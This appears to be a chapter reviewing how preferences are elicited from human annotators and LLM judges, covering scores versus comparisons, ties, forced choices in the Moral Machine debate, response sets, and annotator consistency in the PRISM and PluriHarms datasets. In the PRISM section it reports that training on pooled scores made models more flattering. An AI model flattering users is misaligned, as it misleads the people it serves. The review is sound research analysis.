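Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the cost of this with GPT-5 as the judge. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs, scoring produced a tie 59.8% of the time and comparing 3.9%. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible benefit each format captured:

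recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with comparisons. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the judge's comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, which is better than guessing. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs that were close in quality to 94.1% for those far apart.

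The reference labels are a weakness of this test because Landesberg took them from an earlier stage of the project and does not say whether people supplied them. Sood (2026) reports in *From Scores to Signs* that GPT-5 produced the reference labels in a public sample from the same project. If the larger dataset used the same source, the experiment compared GPT-5 with itself. Landesberg also cautions that comparing responses side by side did not always help when the judge had to find the best of four with a limited number of calls.

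*PersEvalBench* (2026) separates ties from errors more clearly. The benchmark contains 403 pairs in which one response uses a user's personal history appropriately and the other does not. Five judges scored the appropriate response higher in 63.0% of cases, gave both responses the same score in 35.9%, and scored the other response higher in only about 1%. When they compared the responses side by side, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time and were wrong about 11% of the time. Comparisons would therefore work better for someone who must pick a response every time, since breaking the tied scores by coin toss would bring scoring to only about 81% accuracy. Scores might be preferable if a person can review the ties.

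A finer scale can recover some of the detail that scoring loses. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its side-by-side choices on 23.3% of pairs, including pairs that tied in only one format. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probability, lowered this to 14.9%, so the two changes together removed about a third of the conflicts.

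### Is comparing more reliable?

The usual argument for side-by-side choices is that people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to decide that one deserves 86 and the other 81. Comparing also avoids the problem of differing personal standards, because one person applies the same standard to both responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores for aesthetic judgments ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. If a strict annotator scores one response and a lenient annotator scores the other, the difference between the annotators could easily decide which response wins.

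The same annotators also agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. This supports the common claim, but the CoMeDi study found no such advantage for chatbot responses. Whether comparing helps people therefore seems to depend on the material, and perhaps on how much their standards differ.

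Sood argues that LLM judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring them. In his data, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, so the scores were a poor measure. He got the order by subtracting one response's score from the other's, without asking the judge to compare them. His results therefore show that the order of two scores can be useful, but not that a side-by-side question works better. Among 49 pairs of responses to the same request, the judge scored the two responses differently in 26 and ordered 22 of those correctly. It was right on all 18 of those pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, but on only four of the other eight.

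In direct tests, side-by-side comparison has a smaller advantage over scoring on some tasks, and it has problems of its own. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash judged items from iNews using a profile of the person who had rated them. Their comparisons matched the human order at most about 4 percentage points more often than their scores did, and on some measures there was no difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four judges compared passages by their relevance to a search and changed their verdict in roughly 24% to 45% of pairs when the passages swapped places.

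Side-by-side comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each response has one fixed score. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of cases with a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a larger one. A reward model trained on these choices gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce all of them.

How much these errors matter depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are tied to close pairs, which often matter least for recovering an overall ranking of models. A wrong verdict on a close pair also does little harm when a developer is choosing one response to send. The errors are more serious if the same superficial feature repeatedly decides close pairs, because training can then amplify that feature.

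A comparison also cannot show whether the better response is good enough. If a medical chatbot gives two dangerous answers, a comparison can still favor one of them. A developer who wants to block both needs each answer scored separately, on a scale that defines what each score means.

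## Answers the form does not allow

Many forms don't let annotators reject both responses, declare a tie, or answer "it depends" or "cannot say", so annotators choose the closest available answer. A developer who sees only the labels will mistake those answers for preferences. Researchers have to add the missing option and ask again to find out how much it matters.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

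The best-known dispute over a missing answer concerns the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that could not avoid killing someone. Visitors chose between two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing a child or swerving and killing a woman. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) argued that self-driving cars would soon need agreed principles for these situations. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

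The outcomes varied along nine dimensions, including the number of characters at risk, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers measured the weight of each dimension by comparing how often visitors spared characters of each kind, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age:

effect of age = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

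If visitors spared the young in 70% of cases and the old in 40%, the effect of age would be 30 percentage points. Someone who thought the car should ignore age could try to ignore it in every dilemma, but could not state that view.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the format assumes unequal treatment. The published results suggested that people want cars to save women rather than men and the rich rather than the poor, which conflicts with the equal treatment most people say they believe in. So they ran a simpler version of the study, with and without an option to treat people equally.

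Their main experiment analysed the answers of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. They asked about one dimension at a time. A randomly chosen 1,129 of them had to say whether cars should kill group A to save group B or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of a second group chose equal treatment when it was an option. People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have held similar views. At most about 2 of the 88 percentage points can therefore come from people who would still save women if they could choose equal treatment. Nearly everyone else who chose women did so because equal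 treatment wasn't an option.

Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, including one on whether there had been an option to treat people equally. This could have inflated the share choosing equal treatment by removing people who overlooked the option. But even if all 647 had been in the equality group and had rejected equal treatment of men and women, about 64% of the group would still have chosen it.

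### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that the method of measurement can affect the results, and that their visitors could not state a preference for equality. But they objected to the wording of the new option. The two original answers both contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

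Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 people, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Bigman and Gray call this the only substantial departure from their first study, but Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

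The wording may not explain the whole drop. The first study used the samples from both countries, and the second used Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Randomly assigning participants within one sample to the two wordings would have separated the effect of the wording from the difference between the samples.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each dimension, where the middle position meant equal treatment. The team analysed the settings of 585,531 visitors.

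| Dimension | Preference in the dilemmas | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets, more lives, the young, lawful pedestrians | Strong | Not equality |
| Women, the fit, pedestrians over passengers, inaction | Weak | Equality |
| High social status | Present | Equality |

Awad and colleagues conclude that only social status shows a clear gap between what people chose in the dilemmas and what they said they wanted. They think the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

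However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the dilemmas they had just completed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers adjusted too little from the amount they could win, and visitors may also have moved the sliders too little. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the analysis with only the visitors who had moved a given slider, but the starting point may have influenced those visitors too. The visitors had also volunteered, first for the site and then for the sliders.

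Despite their dispute, both sides found that when people could choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status. Their results differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider responses clearly favoured the young. The studies used different samples, wording and starting points, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

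Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have one settled preference that either method could find. The two methods also measure different things. Responses to the dilemmas are used to estimate how much age counts against other considerations when someone has to decide, whereas the direct question asks whether a programmer should let age count at all. A person could be reluctant to kill a child and still oppose a rule that ranks people by age.

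In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people that policy question, and 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status. But this was also a forced choice, with no option for someone who wanted the car to favour children but ignore wealth.

Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto have since put such dilemmas to language models in a large-scale study (2025), which *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence that LLMs exaggerate moral preferences. If such a test compares LLMs with people's forced choices, an LLM that ignores social status will look less human than one that mildly favours high-status characters, even though the visitors who used the sliders mostly asked for equality.

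### When two labels are both reasonable

Developers usually check an LLM judge against the majority label from annotators, which treats every item as having one correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a careful annotator could defend more than one answer. For example, "Well, aren't you a genius" may be an insult or a joke between friends, and an annotator who sees only that line cannot know which.

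They compare forced choices with response-set elicitation, which asks the annotator to mark every reasonable answer. The possible response sets for a yes/no question are "yes", "no" and both. A "maybe" button can capture the same information, as long as the instructions tell annotators to press it whenever both answers are reasonable.

For a single comment and the label "toxic", and leaving careless errors aside, the two forms are related as follows:

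share choosing "toxic" when forced = T + f × E

share accepting "toxic" in a response set = T + E

T is the share of annotators who find only "toxic" reasonable, E is the share who find either answer reasonable, and f is the fraction of E who choose "toxic" when they have to pick one. If T is 20%, E is 50% and f is 0, then 20% choose "toxic" on the forced form, but 70% include it in a response set, where they mark every answer they find reasonable.

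Nobody can work out f from forced choices alone. A comment that 20% of annotators find toxic and 80% find harmless, with nobody in doubt, would produce the same forced answers. Keeping the percentages instead of the majority label does not solve this, because the percentages come from the same forced answers.

### Two judges that swap places

An invented example shows how this affects the choice of a judge. Ten annotators read four comments for a forum. The forum hides a comment if at least half of the annotators think it could reasonably be called toxic. Annotators who find both answers reasonable choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one.

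| Comment | Only "toxic" | Either | Only "not toxic" | Forced majority | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Toxic (7 of 10) | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Not toxic (8 of 10) | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | Not toxic (9 of 10) | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Not toxic (10 of 10) | 1 of 10 |

Judge A takes every comment literally. It calls comment 1 toxic and the others harmless, and it gives the same answers when asked for a response set. Judge B agrees with A on comments 1 and 4. It gives both labels to comments 2 and 3 in a response set, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose.

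| Test | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the annotators' majority on the forced form | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Makes the forum's decision when both sides use response sets | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Using forced-choice labels, the developer would pick A, which then leaves up two comments that seven out of ten annotators thought could be toxic. A matched the forced labels because it failed to detect the insulting reading of comments 2 and 3, which the annotators saw but set aside.

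Response sets do not show which judge is better in general. If the forum hid only comments that at least 80% of annotators accepted as toxic, comments 2 and 3 would stay up and A would again make all four decisions correctly. But the forum would then be choosing how to treat doubtful comments, instead of leaving that choice to the annotators' habits when they are forced to pick one answer.

The same mismatch distorts estimates of how common something is. By the forum's original standard, three of the four comments are toxic, but Judge A would label only one as toxic. A developer who used Judge A to test a chatbot would think the chatbot much safer than the annotators would.

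### How much a badly chosen judge costs

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), found a loss of 34% with five LLMs and one set of online comments. Both figures are worst cases, so a typical loss may be much smaller.

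In the guide to their software, the researchers write that severe changes in rank were common across tasks. In one example, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth under forced-choice validation. They attribute these changes to differences in how people and LLMs resolve doubt when they must pick one answer. The formula represents these differences as different values of f for people and judges.

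The researchers measured performance by the decisions that follow from response sets, so a developer who accepts that standard will naturally do better by using response sets to select judges. A developer who needs the single label an annotator would choose when forced to pick one has less reason to switch. The human data are also partly estimated, because existing datasets usually contain only forced choices and researchers have to reconstruct the response sets that annotators would have given. The size of the loss depends on how often they assume that annotators saw more than one reasonable answer.

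The mathematical model also simplifies people by assuming that everyone with the same response set for an item is equally likely to pick a given answer when forced to choose one. In practice, one annotator may habitually call doubtful comments toxic while another usually calls them non-toxic.

According to the software guide, developers need both kinds of answer for only about 100 items to estimate f and reconstruct the remaining response sets reasonably well. Developers who cannot collect those answers can repeat the analysis under several assumptions about how common doubt is and check whether the same judge ranks first each time.

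### Accepting a share and refusing a swap

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han and colleagues compared two ways of asking people whether a division was fair. They either asked directly or offered a swap and treated a refusal as a sign that the person found the division fair.

The people and LLMs each played one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one case, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to her. Her share is proportional because she values it at no less than a quarter of the treasure, or $59, and she might well call it acceptable. But if another pirate holds the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, worth $101 to the first pirate, the division is not envy-free. She would rather have the other pirate's bundle and would probably swap if she could.

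Her two answers would be consistent, because people can think a share is fair and still want a bigger one. The swap question may therefore measure ambition more than fairness.

The human answers came from an earlier, 2024 experiment with 150 people in the United States and Canada. Each person saw one of five versions of the task and judged ten divisions. Three versions asked whether the share was acceptable, and two offered a swap. The versions also differed in how much people knew about the other pirates' bundles and valuations. Han and colleagues gave LLMs the same questions in the same order.

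| Who answered | Called the share acceptable | Declined to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Offering people a swap lowered the apparent fairness of the divisions by 42 points. Apparent fairness also fell significantly for four of the seven LLMs, but it barely changed for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose for DeepSeek-R1.

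Whether an LLM seems to share people's standards could therefore depend on which question the evaluator asks. GPT-5.6 Terra is 43 points stricter than people when asked for a verdict, but only 5 points from them when offered a swap. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that it agrees with people about which divisions are fair, since two respondents can decline the same number of swaps without declining the same ones.

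Refusals are also hard to interpret because people sometimes decline good offers. In the version that showed everyone's valuations, when a swap was available that would leave both sides at least as well off, people took one less than half the time. They may have been content with what they had, or they may not have worked out the gains. All the LLMs made such swaps more than 80% of the time. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most LLMs never did.

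### What the question did not change

People and LLMs kept roughly the same ranking of divisions whichever question they answered. They most often judged envy-free divisions fair, then proportional ones, and then those that met only weaker standards. One weaker standard is that removing a single item from the other pirate's bundle would end the envy. Han and colleagues found that the LLMs distinguished between these kinds of division more sharply than people did and accepted those that met only the weaker standards much less often.

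The researchers replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, replaced the treasure with a prize or disaster relief, and told the LLMs to be generous or selfish. These changes affected some judgments but did not push all of them in one direction. But asking whether a share was "fair" instead of "acceptable" lowered the approval rate across models, though less for the more advanced ones.

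To see why the two main questions gave different results, Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three LLMs and used another LLM to classify the standard behind each answer. When the question offered a swap and the division was not envy-free, 65% to 97% of the answers relied on the model's own payoff. When the question asked about acceptability, the answers more often relied on tests of proportionality or envy. A second LLM's classifications agreed substantially with the first's (kappa = 0.70). Written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to an answer, but here it fits the pattern of the answers.

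Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a related effect when they supplied the possible answers. They first asked four older LLMs to work out the fairest division. The models seldom proposed the most equal one, although people often do. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a menu of divisions, they consistently chose the most equal one. Choosing from a menu requires less calculation than searching through every possible division, so the models in the first test may have failed to find equal divisions rather than rejected them.

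### Training on the human verdicts

Han and colleagues tried to bring Phi-4's and Gemma 3's answers closer to people's by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on new examples. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions, but mostly by giving the most common human answer. It did not get better at distinguishing between fair and unfair shares. Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40% on the swap questions.

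The table suggests why a model can seem to improve by copying the majority answer. If people call 73% of shares acceptable, a model that answers "yes" every time matches 73% of their answers. Before fine-tuning, the seven LLMs agreed with individual people on 55% to 67% of questions. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people mostly agree with one another.

The researchers blame the small dataset and do not reject fine-tuning in general. They recommend reporting agreement separately for cases that divide people and cases that do not. A single label for each division would still discard the disagreement, so they also call for training data that preserve the full range of human answers.

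### What extra answers cost

Leaving out an answer option can distort the data, but so can adding one. Annotators who want to save effort can press "tie" without reading either response, or tick every label that might apply. People with no opinion may also use these options. That is useful if the developer wants to filter out non-attitudes, but harmful if a careful reading would have produced an opinion.

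Guerdan and colleagues report in their software guide that response sets from hasty annotators still give a reliable ranking of judges, because annotators' mistakes affect every judge's test in the same way. This holds only if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly. Suppose three of ten annotators can see a toxic reading of a comment, and three others tick both boxes to get through the task. With six of ten marking it toxic, the comment passes the forum's 50% threshold. A judge that rightly leaves it up then loses a point to one that hides too much. If annotators take this shortcut mainly on long or difficult comments, the test will favour judges that are strict about those comments.

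Whether response sets take more effort probably depends on the question. Guerdan and colleagues suggest they may be easier for a yes/no question, because a torn annotator no longer has to pick one answer, but slower when there are many options to consider. They report no timings and call for more research.

Ties also leave the developer with fewer verdicts. If annotators call 400 of 1,000 pairs a tie, only 600 show which response they prefer, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 3.1 to 4.0 points. Some of those ties would hide a small but real preference, as many of the equal scores in NVIDIA's data did.

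Forcing a choice recovers those differences only if people break ties for a good reason. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators clearly prefer response A, 10 clearly prefer response B and 70 think them equally good. If ties count as half a win for each side, A wins by 55 to 45. If the form doesn't allow ties and 60% of those 70 annotators choose B because it is longer, B wins by 52 to 48. A reward model trained on the forced answers would score B slightly higher, even though more annotators clearly preferred A.

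A single "tie" button is ambiguous because annotators may press it when both responses are good, when both are bad, when they cannot judge the subject or when the better response depends on who is asking. A developer could keep two good responses and discard two bad ones, but only if annotators have separate buttons for the two cases. A pair that annotators cannot judge should go to someone with the right knowledge.

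Developers can also collect both kinds of answer by asking annotators to mark every acceptable response and then say which one they would choose if they had to. Everyone should get the second question, including those who marked only one response. If it appeared only after a tie, annotators could save time by never reporting ties, much as Eckman and colleagues' annotators leaned towards the label that spared them a question. To limit the extra work, a developer could ask both questions about a small random sample and use a forced choice for the rest.

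## Repeated and reworded questions

A dataset stores a considered preference and a guess in the same form. Asking again can help tell them apart, because a guess is more likely to change. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for annotators who had in effect answered twice, and concluded that many of the answers behind RLHF are not stable preferences. If they are right, better ways of combining answers will not solve the problem, because they cannot recover preferences that annotators never had.

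### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. They take the terms "non-attitude" from Converse's work and "constructed preference" from Slovic's.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different answers to the same item, which gives no reason to prefer anything | Exclude it or give it less weight |
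| Constructed preference | A judgment formed from whatever stood out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Haste, confusion or an effect of the form | Answers that don't fit the content, or that change with the order | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one | Similar answers in every test, which also fit the person's other answers | Use it for training |

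The tests that put the same item to a person twice all use one calculation:

consistency = items answered the same way both times / items answered twice

To measure consistency, a researcher asks a person the same question twice, changing only the date, the wording or the order, and calculates the share of answers that match. For a choice between two responses, someone tossing a coin would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two answers as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other. They also propose a test that uses different items about the same value and measures consistency as the correlation between a person's answers to them.

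Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both make answers change, so a low score is not enough to tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by the content of the response being rated. If someone's scores for a routine greeting vary widely, they infer that the person had no preference. They infer a constructed preference when the scores vary for a response that avoids a contested question, because the person may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next.

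A high score is not proof of a genuine preference either. An annotator who gives every response 80 out of 100 is perfectly consistent.

### When "helpful" means different things

Suppose a student who has failed an exam asks a chatbot for advice. Response A lists the dates for retaking it, and response B consoles the student. Asked which response is more helpful, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses A, while another takes it to mean supportive and chooses B. Each would make the same choice next week or with the responses in reverse order, so both pass the tests. They disagree because they interpreted the question differently, even though it looks like a difference in values.

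To detect whether annotators understood the criterion differently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing them and using differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method that looks for items that two groups answer differently even when their members are alike on the quality being measured. Clearer instructions can resolve differences in how annotators read the criterion, but not differences in their values. The two can be hard to separate, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support.

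Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. They analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people described it differently. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. Annotators with these different ideas could easily disagree about which of two responses is more truthful. However, the study used general statements rather than judgments of responses, so it cannot show how often such disagreements change a label. Sorting the statements was also subjective, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

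### The same response, scored again

Those statements come from PRISM, one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations with LLMs and 68,371 scored responses. Kirk, Liu and colleagues describe the scoring in *PRISM-X* (2026). A participant wrote an opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two responses at every turn.

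Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. For PRISM, they required a similarity of at least 0.9. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. Of the 683 candidate pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

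In 70 of those 136 pairs, the prompts matched but the responses did not match exactly, so the different scores may have been justified. Ghafouri and colleagues removed these pairs and some others, leaving 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. In the most striking case, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

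The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts (9%) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference (2%). They classified only cases they had already selected as inconsistent, so the 57% does not mean that most PRISM scores, or even most repeated scores, are non-attitudes.

The classification also gives little support to the paper's broader claim that these failures are common for judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned either factual questions or generic remarks such as greetings and thanks. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks was a non-attitude, and only four of the 44 cases were about values. Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to judge whether a preference was plausible, so some link between content and category was inevitable, though they regard that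 link as support for their scheme.

PRISM's design also suggests other explanations for the scores. People who opened with "Hello" would usually have seen several greetings together. The same reply could deserve a higher score beside a clumsy greeting than beside a warm one, much as Eckman and colleagues' annotators found tweets more hateful after seeing milder ones. People also had a reason to exaggerate small differences, because their highest score decided which model they talked to next.

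Some of the other pairs may be identical responses shown side by side rather than repeats over time, because after the opening turn both responses came from the same model, which could have produced the same text twice. One person gave the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" scores of 100 and 50. The reply mentioned tips on investing, and that exchange probably did not occur word for word in two separate conversations. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit on purpose when the slider hides the number. If the sliders started in the middle, some of these people may have left one untouched, which would make the difference in scores a measurement artifact rather than a sign of a non-attitude.

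The estimated rate of inconsistency depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool and find that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) are inconsistent. They do not explain why this rate is so much higher than 19.9%. The larger pool may include different responses to the same message, which people should often score differently. Their statement that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs (56.4%) appears to rest on this larger pool.

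### What the same people preferred two years later

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back about two years later, and 530 took part. The researchers showed each participant their original statement about how an AI should behave and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it did. This suggests that preferences were stable, but the test is weak because people tend to agree with statements they are asked about. Asking participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a stronger test.

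The participants then talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and scored and ranked them. They ranked their highest-scoring model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The answers were therefore far from random, although people gave them within minutes of each other and may have remembered their scores when ranking.

Kirk and colleagues had trained one of these models on the pooled PRISM scores. It was 1.6 times as likely as the original model to be ranked first by participants, so the old scores contained usable information despite their inconsistencies. But much of the improvement came from longer responses, and training on the scores also made models more flattering. The scores could predict what people would favor in a short conversation, but not whether they would still value it after months of use.

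### The same request in other words

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts to a chatbot, not its responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of related prompts. About 100 people had rated both prompts in each pair, giving 673 comparisons.

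These comparisons test a change in the wording of the item, not of the question. Everyone answered the same question about harm throughout. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests:

| Pair | Average harm rating of each prompt | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
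| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In 16.7% of comparisons across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such differences as constructed preferences, because only the wording of the request changed.

Only the reactor pair shows a clear effect of wording on the average rating. For the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 points because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Ordinary inconsistency could produce that pattern even if the wording stayed the same. To separate inconsistency from the effect of wording, the researchers would also have needed people to rate an identical prompt twice.

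Whether the prompts are equivalent is also debatable. One app prompt asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps without that limit. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated intention to avoid harm as a real difference when they compare two prompts about self-injury. By that rule, the app prompts are not equivalent either. A single researcher judged all seven pairs, and the paper acknowledges that others could reasonably disagree.

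In the remaining four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. People rated the prompt meant to be milder more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons. But the paper's headline figure for PluriHarms, 35.7% inconsistent pairs (240 of 673), counts every difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent, even when the prompt meant to be worse got the higher rating. The appendix classes 106 such comparisons as consistent. Counting them that way lowers the inconsistent share to about 20%. The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.

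Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two pairs of prompts adapted from PluriHarms. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). They report that only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. The survey included too few people and prompts to add much to the larger analysis.

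### Removing half of the annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three LLMs sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

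A low ratio means that someone rates prompts on one theme more alike than prompts picked at random, which is different from answering a repeated question consistently. Suppose five privacy prompts range from mild to severe. Annotator A rates them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 100, with a variance of 14. Annotator B rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If random sets of five have a variance of 800 for both people, A's ratio is about 0.02 and B's is 1. B counts as far more inconsistent, even if B would give the same ratings next week and varied them only because some requests are worse than others.

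Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The way the ratio is calculated could contribute to this result, because someone who rates almost everything in a harmful theme near 100 gets both a high average and a low ratio.

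They then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking the majority label, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the half with lower ratios, instead of from everyone, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it for 11. They report in the main text that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts, but do not show how this percentage follows from the counts.

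The paper's discussion describes the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the appendix shows that it removed half of all annotators. Removing a random half would probably change some labels too, and the researchers do not report that comparison. The filter also changes the average rating less than the abstract suggests. The two halves differ by 13.2 points, so removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

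Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce a better reward model. Testing that would require training one reward model on all the annotations and another on the filtered ones, then comparing both with judgments that the filter did not affect.

### Inattention, noise and stress

A simpler explanation for the changing answers is that some annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and answered clear cases consistently, but they give no separate figures for this group. They also point out that inconsistency varied with the content, but this does not rule out inattention, since people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a political argument.

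Another objection is that statistical methods can already handle unreliable answers, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Random answers also do limited damage. If annotators with a real preference choose response A 80% of the time, the difference in fitted scores is 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are replaced with coin tosses, A wins 74% of the time and the difference shrinks to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

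Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model can learn from preferences that vary with context, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth recording. But they argue that non-attitudes and wording effects need different treatment, and that a standard noise model cannot correct errors that all go in the same direction. The general point is sound, but their evidence that the errors do so comes from the inconsistency ratio, which may measure how finely people distinguish between prompts.

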